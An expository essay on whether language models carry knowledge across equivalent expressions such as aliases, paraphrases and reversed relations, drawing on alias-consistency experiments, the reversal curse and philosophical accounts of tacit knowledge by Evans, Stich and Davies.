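# Can Language Models Treat Equivalent Concepts as Equivalent? The Limits of Tacit Knowledge in Machine Learning Systems

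## What it means to treat two expressions as equivalent

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. A model can answer factual questions this way, but its answer may depend on which of several equivalent wordings the question uses. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They asked Pythia-12B, an openly published model from 2023 that is small by current standards, for David Guetta's occupation, and it answered "DJ". When they asked for the occupation of Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor". The man and the fact are the same in both questions, which differ only in surface form, meaning the words or name used to express something.

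The model does not always answer more accurately when a question uses the subject's better-known name. It wrongly named baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly named soccer when the question used his alias, Pepillo II. Some changes of name do not affect the answer, as when the model gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". These examples come from RedirectQA, a set of questions that pairs each fact with several names for its subject.

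Someone who knows that Jack Back is David Guetta can apply whatever they know about him under one name to the other. It is harder to tell whether a language model can do this, partly because much of what it has learned is tacit knowledge, which guides its answers but isn't written down anywhere as a sentence or a rule. In a model such as Pythia-12B, nobody can simply look up whether the two names share an entry.

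### Where a model's facts are

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is usually trained by next-token prediction, in which it receives the beginning of a text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into probabilities, so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Pythia-12B has about 12 billion weights, and its training text, a public collection called "the Pile", contains roughly 300 billion tokens. If "DJ" often follows "David Guetta" in the Pile, the model learns to give "DJ" a higher probability in that position. The procedure does not separately record which names refer to the same person, so any connection between Guetta and Jack Back has to come from the same small changes to the weights.

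Developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. They may want it to follow instructions or, in an experiment, to learn a fact about an invented person. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, as the original training did, so a fact learned this way is also stored knowledge (or "parametric knowledge"), which the model can use without seeing it again. In-context information, by contrast, is in the text the model is reading when it answers.

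The experiment with Guetta involved both. Nishida and colleagues placed fifteen sample questions with answers before each test question to show the model what an answer should look like. None of the samples concerned the same kind of fact, so "DJ" had to come from the weights. Adding the sentence "Jack Back is a pseudonym of David Guetta" would have made it a different test, because the model could then have found the connection in the prompt.

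### Kinds of equivalence

Paraphrase is the most familiar kind of equivalence and also the loosest. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", for example, share no words. Many pairs are equivalent only in context. "We met at the club" matches "We met at the nightclub" if the club was a nightclub rather than a sports club, and disliking chihuahuas does not necessarily mean disliking dogs.

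*Apples to Apples?* (2026) goes further and argues that paraphrases are "rarely semantically equivalent". "Do you know how to play chess?" is about the rules, while "Can you play chess?" may also be about whether a board is available or whether this is a good time for a game. The paper calls this pair a "quasi-paraphrase" instead, and it questions whether even pairs like "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" are equivalent.

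The paper's warning is fair, but it concerns whether a model should find two paraphrases equally probable as text, which is a stricter demand than most question-answering tests make. Those tests require only that both wordings have the same correct answer, so "What is Guetta's occupation?" and "What does Guetta do for a living?" pass easily even if they differ in nuance. Researchers still have to check that each rewording preserves the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used one model to judge whether each rewording asked for exactly the same information, and a second to confirm that the original and the rewording entailed each other. When people then reviewed about 1,250 pairs, agreement ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset. An inconsistency of a few per cent in such a test could therefore come from the questions rather than the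 model.

According to *Apples to Apples?*, translation preserves meaning more closely than paraphrase because a translator has to match the source text rather than just keep its gist. For example, "What is David Guetta's occupation?" and "Was ist David Guetta von Beruf?" leave little room for a difference in meaning. Even so, two good translators will produce different sentences. When the paper compared how well models predicted English text and two independent German translations of it, the ranking of the languages varied on samples of up to 100 sentences and became stable only at around 500.

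Two names for one entity look like a stricter case, since "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" refer to the same man and whatever is true of him is true under either name. Reports of what somebody believes complicate this. The philosopher Gottlob Frege set out the problem in "On Sense and Reference" (1892), and the standard example uses two old names for Venus: Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery, although both sentences equate Venus with itself. Frege argued that a name has both a reference, the object it names, and a sense, the way it presents that object. If Anna does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, "Anna believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening" can be true while "Anna believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening" is false, at least on the ordinary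 reading.

So a model that swapped aliases everywhere would also make mistakes. A fan who has never heard of David Guetta's pseudonym, Jack Back, may believe that Guetta is a DJ without believing that Jack Back is one. Swapping the names can also change the answer to a question about how a name is spelled. A model should treat the names as interchangeable wherever swapping them preserves truth, and only there.

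Statements of a relation and its inverse can be strictly equivalent. For example, "Anna is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a child of Anna" each imply the other. But "Ben is Anna's child" is not equivalent to "Anna is Ben's mother", which also implies that Anna is a woman. Questions about the two directions can also differ in difficulty, and a fair test has to allow for that. Asking who Ben's mother is requires one name, while asking who Anna's children are may require four.

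Logical and mathematical equality is the strictest kind of equivalence. The number 0.25 equals 1/4 in every context, and Faghih and colleagues count the two as the same answer when they score a model. But even a strict equivalence can be hard to see. Frege's example, which Wahle retells, is a triangle with lines *a*, *b* and *c* drawn from its corners to the midpoints of the opposite sides. The point where *a* and *b* cross is also the point where *b* and *c* cross. This is a theorem, and someone can understand both descriptions without knowing it.

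### Three explanations for one wrong answer

Pythia-12B answers "DJ" for Guetta and "actor" for Jack Back. There are at least three possible explanations, and these two answers alone can't distinguish between them. The model may not have learned that both names refer to the same person. It may have learned this but fail to use it, so that it would confirm that Jack Back is Guetta and still call him an actor. Or it may have no stable answer for either name, in which case "DJ" was correct by chance and another attempt at the Guetta question could also have produced a wrong answer.

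An obvious way to check whether a model is missing the link between two expressions is to ask about it. Nishida and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to Pythia-12B such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?", with two false pairs for every true one. The model accepted 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones. The average of the two figures is 52%, and guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the link is often missing in Pythia-12B, but the evidence is weak, because the model tended to answer "no" whether the pair was true or false, and a yes-or-no question is one more wording that it may handle badly. The model may also encode the link even when it answers wrongly, since *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's hidden states, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, can encode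 a correct answer that the model does not give.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test for unused knowledge from behaviour alone. They take a question that a model got wrong and ask it again with different wording, instructions and decoding settings, none of which adds information. If any attempt succeeds, they call the error a semantic illusion. If every attempt fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. They ran the test on short factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With ten rewordings per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations; in the other 2%, the model expressed doubt. When they added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share of semantic illusions was almost unchanged at 64%, but confabulations fell to 4% and expressed doubt rose to 32%.

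Kim and colleagues stress that the labels depend on the rewordings tried. Further attempts can only move an error from confabulation to semantic illusion, so the 36% labeled confabulation is an upper bound on what the models could not reach. The recoverable errors may also overstate what the models know, which seems at least as serious a problem. The median recoverable question was answered correctly on only 17% of thirty paraphrases by Gemma and 13% by Llama. With that many attempts, some correct answers may be guesses, and a model that answers correctly one time in seven is close to having no stable answer. The test also checks only whether a model stores a fact, not whether it links two names for the same person. A model that recovers "DJ" for Guetta after a few rewordings stores his occupation, but it may never have connected him with Jack Back.

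One can test whether an answer is unstable in itself by repeating the identical prompt and comparing the variation with that across paraphrases. The results depend heavily on the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) did this for models that use images to score a robot's progress on an instruction. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 over ten identical requests and 0.52 across paraphrases, so the instability clearly came mostly from the wording. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 42 language models on open-ended prompts, using random sampling. Answers had an average similarity of 0.821 when the prompt was fixed and 0.781 across paraphrases, so most of the variation was present even without rewording.

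Stronger models also tend to answer more consistently. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Llama-3.1 split close to evenly between yes and no when researchers rephrased a question, while Qwen3, Gemini-2.5-pro and o4-mini nearly always gave the same answer. Chance would also produce an even split, so a missing link between two wordings would be an odd explanation for it.

The scoring can also fail. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that gave "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch. The answer key had "Tuckahoe marble", so strict matching marked the answer wrong.

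### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Consistency can mean how often a model gives the same answer to equivalent inputs, or how often its answers to them are either all correct or all incorrect. Nishida and colleagues use the second definition, which counts two different wrong answers as consistent.

If a model answers 100 pairs of equivalent questions with 80% accuracy under each wording, it makes 20 errors under the first wording and 20 under the second. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how many of these errors fall on the same pairs. The outcomes agree on all 100 pairs if every error is shared, but on only 60 if none are, because 40 pairs then have one right and one wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the expected agreement is the chance that both answers are right plus the chance that both are wrong: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or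 68 pairs. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula to compare image classifiers with people.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong | Pairs that agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same pair | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | −0.25 |
| Independently | 64 | 4 | 32 | 68 | 0 |
| Always on the same pair | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

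Kappa, in the last column, corrects for chance. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from independent errors, and divides by the largest possible gain over chance, here 0.32. This correction is necessary because raw agreement rises with accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two respondents who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of questions even if their errors are independent. At the low end of accuracy, Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, got 0.0% of questions right on SimpleQA, a hard set of short factual questions, in both the original wording and paraphrase, so it was almost perfectly consistent in the right-or-wrong sense.

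In a preliminary run, Nishida and colleagues compared 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name of the subject. Pythia-12B was right under both names in 4,285 pairs, wrong under both in 6,775, right only under the main name in 2,821, and right only under the alternative name in 608. The outcomes therefore agree in 76.3% of pairs. But the model's accuracy was 49% under the main names and 34% under the alternatives, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.52. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a gap between two accuracies lowers the highest kappa possible, which here is about 0.69. The model's answers under the two names clearly draw on something in common, but it got 40% of the facts it knew under the main name wrong under the alternative.

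An average can hide this kind of loss when gains elsewhere offset it. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, with random sampling switched off. Accuracy typically differed by no more than five percentage points between the original questions and their paraphrases, yet the grade changed on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, because factual questions could also be graded "not attempted". GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% of the SimpleQA questions as originally worded and on 6.8% by majority vote over the wordings, so at most 15.9% of questions can have changed between right and not right. The reported mismatch was 21.8%, so at least a quarter of it must be between a wrong answer and no answer.

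The same researchers report two further scores: the share of questions that a model answers correctly under at least one wording, and the share that it answers correctly under all of them. They treat the first as an approximate upper bound on what the model has stored and the second as a measure of what a user can rely on. If different names count as different wordings, Pythia-12B passes on Guetta's occupation by the first score but fails by the second.

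## Tacit knowledge and the claim that its scope is limited

Decades before large language models existed, some philosophers argued that tacit knowledge is limited in scope, so that it guides one kind of behaviour and is of little use for anything else. If this also holds for the facts in a language model, it is less surprising that Pythia-12B gets Guetta's occupation wrong when the question calls him Jack Back.

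### Two senses of "tacit"

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the term into use with *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, and cyclists can keep their balance, without being able to explain how. In Polanyi's sense, knowledge is tacit when its owner cannot put it into words, so an apprentice has to pick it up by watching and practising. This sense fits language models badly because they express whatever they know in words, as when Pythia-12B produces the word "DJ".

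Another sense comes from the study of grammar. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that every speaker of a language has mastered a system of rules for forming and interpreting its sentences, mostly without being aware of the rules. In one of his examples, "I expected a specialist to examine John" and "I expected John to be examined by a specialist" are equivalent, in that they are true in the same circumstances. Replacing "expected" with "persuaded" removes the equivalence, because the first sentence is then about persuading the specialist and the second about persuading John. English speakers see this as soon as someone points it out, but few could state the rule behind it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, philosophers call such knowledge tacit because people who have it can rarely say what they know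 and have little or no conscious access to it.

Polanyi's cyclist can't state any rules either, but Chomsky uses grammatical rules to explain what speakers do. That explanation is wrong if the speaker's mind works by other rules that give the same results. The philosopher W. V. Quine pressed this objection in "Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory" (1970). He imagined Danish schoolboys learning English, half from one grammar and half from another. The grammars have different rules but allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. In Quine's terms, both sets of rules fit every boy's behaviour, but each set guides only half the boys. Because the boys learned their rules explicitly, a visitor could ask them which rules they follow. Native speakers can't answer that question, so Quine asked what could make it true that one grammar guides them while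 the other merely fits their behaviour.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a similar problem for neural networks. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may be using the rule that pointy ears mean a cat or the rule that slitted pupils do. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which of the two it uses. But no picture or sentence can show which set of rules is in use when both sets agree on every possible input, as the grammars in the Danish schools do.

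### Evans's two speakers

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a solution in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He argued that two speakers may understand every sentence in the same way but differ in what causes their understanding, and that this difference shows when they learn or forget something. "How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?" (Wright, 1986) works through Evans's example in detail and criticises the conclusions he drew from it.

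The example is a tiny language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* is a name for John and F means "is bald", then F*a* means that John is bald. One theory of this language lists the 100 sentences with their meanings. Another has 21 axioms. Ten give the bearer of each name, ten give the condition for each predicate to apply to something, and the last makes a sentence true if and only if the bearer of its name satisfies its predicate. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so they pose Quine's problem on a small scale.

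Evans took them to describe different speakers. The list describes a sentence-by-sentence speaker, who has 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. The axioms describe a word-by-word speaker, who has 20 underlying states, one for each word. On Evans's definition, this speaker tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if and only if she has the following disposition: for any predicate whose meaning she tacitly knows, if she hears that predicate combined with *a*, she will judge the utterance to be true if and only if John satisfies it. Evans used "disposition" to mean the state that causes these judgements, not just a regularity in them. When the word-by-word speaker hears F*a*, her states for F and *a* together cause her response. The state for *a* also helps to cause her responses to the nine other sentences that contain *a*.

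Suppose both speakers have learned only 19 sentences, the ten that contain *a* and the nine others that contain F. Every word of the language occurs in these 19, so the word-by-word speaker can understand the remaining 81 without another lesson, while the sentence-by-sentence speaker has to learn them all. The two would also lose knowledge differently. If an injury destroys one of the word-by-word speaker's states, she loses ten sentences at once, whereas the sentence-by-sentence speaker can lose F*a* and keep the other 99. Similarly, if F came to mean "is hungry", the word-by-word speaker would have to relearn one word and the sentence-by-sentence speaker ten sentences.

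Evans thought that an account of what goes on in speakers' brains would settle the matter, and that evidence about learning and loss would count strongly even before anyone had such an account. Wright thinks researchers would instead use that evidence to decide which account of the brain to believe. On either view, the evidence answers part of Quine's challenge, because two theories that fit the same 100 judgements still predict different patterns of learning and loss.

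Wright doubts, though, that these patterns show tacit knowledge of what words mean. Someone could keep the plain list of 100 meanings and add that a single physical state helps to cause the speaker's grasp of every sentence containing *a*. That would describe the word-by-word speaker equally well. Wright also points out that the word-by-word theory has 21 axioms, while the speaker has only 20 states. Nothing in her corresponds to the axiom about combining names with predicates, although the theory would be useless without it. Wright also objects that Evans defines knowledge of a name through knowledge of predicates and knowledge of a predicate through knowledge of names.

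Wright suggests instead treating speakers somewhat like homing pigeons. A theorist would first work out a program that could guide a device home, and then find out how the bird embodies it. The bird's states wouldn't have to match the program's axioms one to one. This looser account would suit a neural network better, since a network might follow a rule without having a separate part for it, but Wright concedes that nobody has made clear what it means to "embody" information. His objections also don't remove the contrast between the two speakers, who differ in what they have to learn whether or not one of them should be credited with knowing axioms.

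### An eleventh name

Suppose the language gains an eleventh name, *k*, a second name for John. This adds ten sentences, from F*k* to O*k*. The sentence-by-sentence speaker has to learn all ten, even though each means the same as a sentence he already understands. The word-by-word speaker has to learn only that *k* denotes John.

The questions put to Pythia-12B were about facts, and knowing whether a sentence is true takes more than understanding it. Suppose both speakers have also learned which of the ten sentences about *a* are true. If the sentence-by-sentence speaker stores these facts sentence by sentence too, he has ten more things to learn about *k*. What the word-by-word speaker still has to learn depends on how she learned the new name. If someone introduced *k* while pointing at a man she recognised as John, she can immediately apply everything she knows about John. If she didn't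 recognise him, she can understand all ten new sentences, since she knows which man they are about, but she may not know that he is bald. She is like someone who uses the names Hesperus and Phosphorus without knowing that they refer to the same planet. She also needs to know that *k* is *a*, and to be able to use that knowledge.

So a speaker can combine words freely and still fail on aliases. A language model that answers sensibly about Jack Back in many different sentences may have a stable state for that name, much as the word-by-word speaker has one for *k*, but that state may not be connected to what the model has stored about Guetta.

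### States that serve one purpose

The argument that tacit knowledge has a limited scope starts from a contrast with belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) used "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs. He argued that people can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, but have no such access to most subdoxastic states. He also called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help someone infer almost any other, whereas a subdoxastic state can lead to only a narrow range of beliefs.

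His main example is again grammar. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that it is a rule of English, you will probably conclude that he is. But if your mind merely uses the rule to process language, without believing that it is a rule of English, you won't draw that conclusion, even though you rely on the rule whenever you understand a sentence that involves it.

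Stich's other examples come from perception. In experiments by the psychologist E. H. Hess, men compared two photographs of the same woman, one of which Hess had retouched to enlarge her pupils. They generally found her more attractive in the retouched picture but couldn't say how the pictures differed. Each man's mind must have registered the size of the pupils, because it affected his judgement. Yet if he had also noticed that her earlobes were larger in that picture, he probably wouldn't have concluded that several of her features were larger. The information about her pupils affected his opinion of her looks but apparently little else.

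Evans drew a similar contrast between animals and people. A rat that has fallen ill after eating some food will avoid it, and avoidance is all that its supposed belief that the food is poisonous ever produces. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, warn her family about it, feed it to an enemy or take tiny doses to build up resistance. Her belief is, as Evans put it, "at the service of" indefinitely many projects, and how she uses it depends on what else she believes and wants. Evans argued that tacit knowledge of an axiom resembles the rat's disposition, because its only use is in forming beliefs about what sentences mean. Wright suspects that this argument is decisive, and adds that we can at least imagine a rat slipping the food into an experimenter's tea, while it is much harder to imagine what else anyone could do with tacit knowledge that *a* denotes John.

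The philosopher John Campbell objected to this contrast, arguing that some ordinary knowledge also serves few projects, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright answers that such knowledge still combines with whatever else its owner believes and wants, so she can use it to pass an exam or keep quiet about it to avoid spoiling the book for a friend. Gilbert Harman rejected the boundary itself. He held that seeing involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onwards and that inference is a relation between beliefs, so he counted even the earliest visual states as beliefs. Stich agrees that inference may begin that early, but replies that calling these states beliefs would not remove the psychological difference. He thinks psychologists would only need a new word for the states that people can report and reason from freely.

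We can also at least imagine a state that has one of his two marks of belief without the other. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a person who is disposed to judge that a principle of syntax is true and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A language model that could report the link between Jack Back and Guetta but didn't reason from it would be in much the same position.

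This suggests why a failure to carry knowledge across an equivalence could be a symptom of limited scope. Someone who believes that Guetta is a DJ and then learns that Jack Back is Guetta can combine these two premises to conclude that Jack Back is a DJ. If she only had a disposition to say "DJ" on hearing "David Guetta", comparable to the rat's avoidance of one food, she could not draw that conclusion, because she would have no premise to combine with the news about the pseudonym.

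But a missing link between the two names would produce the same failure. A failure is evidence of isolation only if the link was available, and there is some evidence that it often wasn't for Pythia-12B. Success is also ambiguous, because a model may have been trained on the same fact separately under each name. Isolation also comes in degrees, and Stich describes subdoxastic states as only "largely" cut off from beliefs. The comparison with the rat would be too harsh for Pythia-12B, because its answers under two names for the same subject agreed far more often than chance would predict.

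### Davies's three conditions

Evans wrote about speakers, but Martin Davies, a philosopher who had developed Evans's account, applied it to artificial neural networks in "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990). "Connectionist" was then the usual name for systems that work through many simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs are the ones the rule requires, however it arrives at them. It has explicit knowledge of the rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, as a program with a database does. For Davies, tacit knowledge requires more than conformity but does not require a stored statement of the rule.

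Budding illustrates his three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris", and it completes prompts about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin".

- *Semantic description.* The network's inputs and outputs have to represent something. These do, since the prompts are about the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate and the outputs name cities.
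- *Causal systematicity.* Where several inputs and their outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the network has to be responsible for all of them. Davies's phrase for such a mechanism is a "causal common factor". All prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower would have to reach "Paris" through one such factor, and all prompts about the Brandenburg Gate would have to reach "Berlin" through another.
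- *Syntactic structure.* Inputs that share a meaning also have to share some property in the network's own representation of them, and this property has to determine which mechanism handles them. For example, one unit might be active whenever a prompt concerns the Eiffel Tower and at no other time.

Causal systematicity matters most, and it restates the difference between Evans's two speakers. A network could instead have memorised each prompt with its answer, using a separate process for each pair. It would then conform to the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without knowing it tacitly. The two kinds of network may give identical answers, but an experimenter can tell them apart by altering their internal processes. Altering the common factor for the Eiffel Tower changes the answers to all prompts about its location, whereas altering one process in the memorising network changes only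 one answer. Budding also uses this point to respond to Quine, since the experiment identifies which rule is at work inside a system and does not rely on its behaviour alone.

Davies defines a process as causally systematic only *relative to a pattern*, and this qualification matters a great deal for aliases. The French also call the Eiffel Tower "la dame de fer", the iron lady. A network might handle all prompts containing "Eiffel Tower" through one mechanism and all prompts containing "la dame de fer" through another. It would be causally systematic relative to each name, and would pass any test that varied only the rest of the sentence. But it would not be causally systematic relative to the tower itself, because prompts with the same meaning would produce "Paris" through different mechanisms. Changing one mechanism would not change the other, so a network that learned something new about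 the Eiffel Tower might not apply it to la dame de fer. To show that a model has tacit knowledge of a fact about the tower, and not just of how to continue sentences containing a certain name, an experimenter has to vary the name as well.

Davies argued that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units, rather than any single unit, stands for a thing. Such patterns vary with context. In Budding's illustration, the word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so inputs about coffee may have no pattern in common. If they share no property, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will handle them all. In a program that manipulates symbols, by contrast, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. Davies concluded that tacit knowledge requires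 causal systematicity, which in turn requires syntactic structure.

The weak point in Davies's argument is the step from different patterns to different mechanisms. Slightly different patterns may still set off the same process, just as two people's handwritten versions of a letter can both be legible. Budding argues that in language models it is enough for similar meanings to have similar representations. Davies's argument also has the odd consequence of putting a network that generalises well from "drinking coffee" to "a cup of coffee" in the same class as a table that lists every input with its output, since neither meets the conditions. Even so, his worry is more serious for aliases such as "David Guetta" and "Jack Back", which, unlike the two coffee phrases, have no word in common. Any property that the two names share as inputs has to come from what the network has learned.

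### Systematicity in thought

Davies was writing during a larger dispute about whether neural networks could explain how people think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical theory holds that the mind is something like a digital computer that processes a symbolic language. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended this theory in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988) by appealing to what they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The classical theory explains this easily, because both thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement, and a mind that can form one can therefore form the other. They argued that nothing about a neural network requires the two abilities to occur together, so a trainer could produce a network that had only one. A network might contain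 symbols and rules for arranging them, but in their view it would then just be one way of building a classical machine.

Their sentences differ in meaning, so the argument is about recombining parts and not directly about equivalence. Evans's word-by-word speaker is systematic in their sense, since she can combine any name with any predicate, but she may still fail to realise that *k* is *a*. Like Davies's argument, though, theirs requires a system to have something that stays the same across sentences and causes the system to treat them in related ways.

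The philosopher David Chalmers replied in "Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations" (1990) with an experiment on equivalent wordings. He used a network that compressed each sentence into a single pattern of activity, with no separate part for each word. He then trained a second network to turn the patterns for active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", into the patterns for their passive versions, such as "Michael is loved by John". The second network also converted sentences that he had left out of its training, and it did so without first unpacking the patterns into words. So a network can respond to the structure of a sentence even if its representation contains no symbols that an observer could pick out. But Chalmers trained the network specifically to make this conversion, so his result doesn't show that a network that learns something from an active sentence can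 use it to answer a question in the passive.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin gave a more general answer in 1990, in response to a similar proposal by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. They accepted for the sake of argument that a network can be systematic, but said that this does not explain why human thought seems to be systematic as a rule, since a network's might not be. The answer has some force as a point about human psychology, but symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write Evans's sentence-by-sentence speaker as a classical program with a separate entry for each of the 100 sentences, and the program would learn nothing about *k* from information about *a*. A network that brought "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" to a common internal state could apply to one name what it had learned under the other, whether or not that state counted as a symbol.

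## The view that models learn one-way associations between words

Some researchers doubt that language models form common internal states of this kind. They think a model learns which words tend to follow which others, and that each association works only in the order used in the training text. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) calls this "directional pattern memorization". If a model's training text often states that Jack Back is David Guetta, always in that order, the model should be able to say who Jack Back is but may be unable to give Guetta's pseudonym.

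The main evidence comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that require "B is A". The paper's first example is Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman to travel to space. Anyone who has learned this about her can also answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", and the step hardly seems to need any reasoning.

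### Invented celebrities

The training text of a large model probably gives Tereshkova's name and description in both orders, so a clean test needs facts the model can't have seen before. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, and paired each name with a description. For example, Daphne Barrington became the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They intended each description to fit exactly one person.

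The researchers divided the facts into three groups of thirty. The name always came before the description in one group and always after it in another. The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model had a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases for each order used. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and tested them with new wordings on the two groups that appeared in only one order.

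After description-first training, the largest model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. After name-first training, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. The 50% is low partly because answers had to match word for word, which is harder for a long description than for a name. Picking one of thirty names at random would have been right about 3% of the time.

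A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something about the reverse direction, since the right name could have become more probable without becoming the most probable. To check this, Berglund and colleagues gave the models descriptions from the name-first group and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one. (A log-probability closer to zero means a likelier name.) In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the wrong one. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference. The wrong name had a slightly higher average in eleven of them, but all the runs used the same thirty facts, so this may only reflect those particular names.

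This result is the most telling one for the one-way view. GPT-3 had learned the name-first facts well enough to reproduce half the descriptions word for word, but the descriptions did not make the names more likely.

The researchers tried to eliminate the failure and could not. Llama-7B, an openly published model, also failed. When trained on 40,000 documents instead of a few thousand, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. The researchers also trained some Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer this question with that answer" and others on "Answer with that answer when you see this question". Both forms ask for the same behaviour, and they tested every model by asking it the question. Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights answered over 80% of new questions correctly when the question came first in the instruction,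 and under 7% when the answer came first.

Berglund and colleagues cite research by Grosse and colleagues (2023) suggesting that the failure is not limited to fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences, which is an unusual way to learn. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual texts from a model's original training contributed to its outputs, in models of up to 52 billion weights. Texts in which A came before B did far more to make B likely after A than texts in the opposite order. Likewise, texts with the English first contributed much more to translation from English to Mandarin than texts with the Mandarin first. The estimates rest on a series of approximations, and the models were private, but the agreement is still useful evidence because the method is so different from fine-tuning.

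*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence of the form "A is B" can't always be reversed to "B is A". For example, "Uriah Hawthorne is a composer" does not make Hawthorne the right answer whenever someone mentions a composer. This could help explain why a model doesn't learn a general habit of reversing sentences, but it doesn't justify the failure on "Abyssal Melodies", which had only one composer.

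### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts GPT-4 learned in its ordinary training. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for each one's mother and father. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for a child of each parent, ten times per parent, and counted a success if GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For instance, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. A chart caption in the paper gives 28% instead of 33%.

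The two percentages usually quoted for this result, 79% and 33%, have different denominators. GPT-4 named 79% of all the parents that the researchers asked for, but the 33% is the share of children it named among only the pairs in which it had already named the parent. Its score for naming the parent in those pairs was 100% by construction, so the gap on the same facts is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%. The gap is also partly an effect of selection, because the researchers kept only pairs in which GPT-4 could name the parent. If they had started from the parents and kept only pairs in which it could name the child, the selection would have favoured the other direction.

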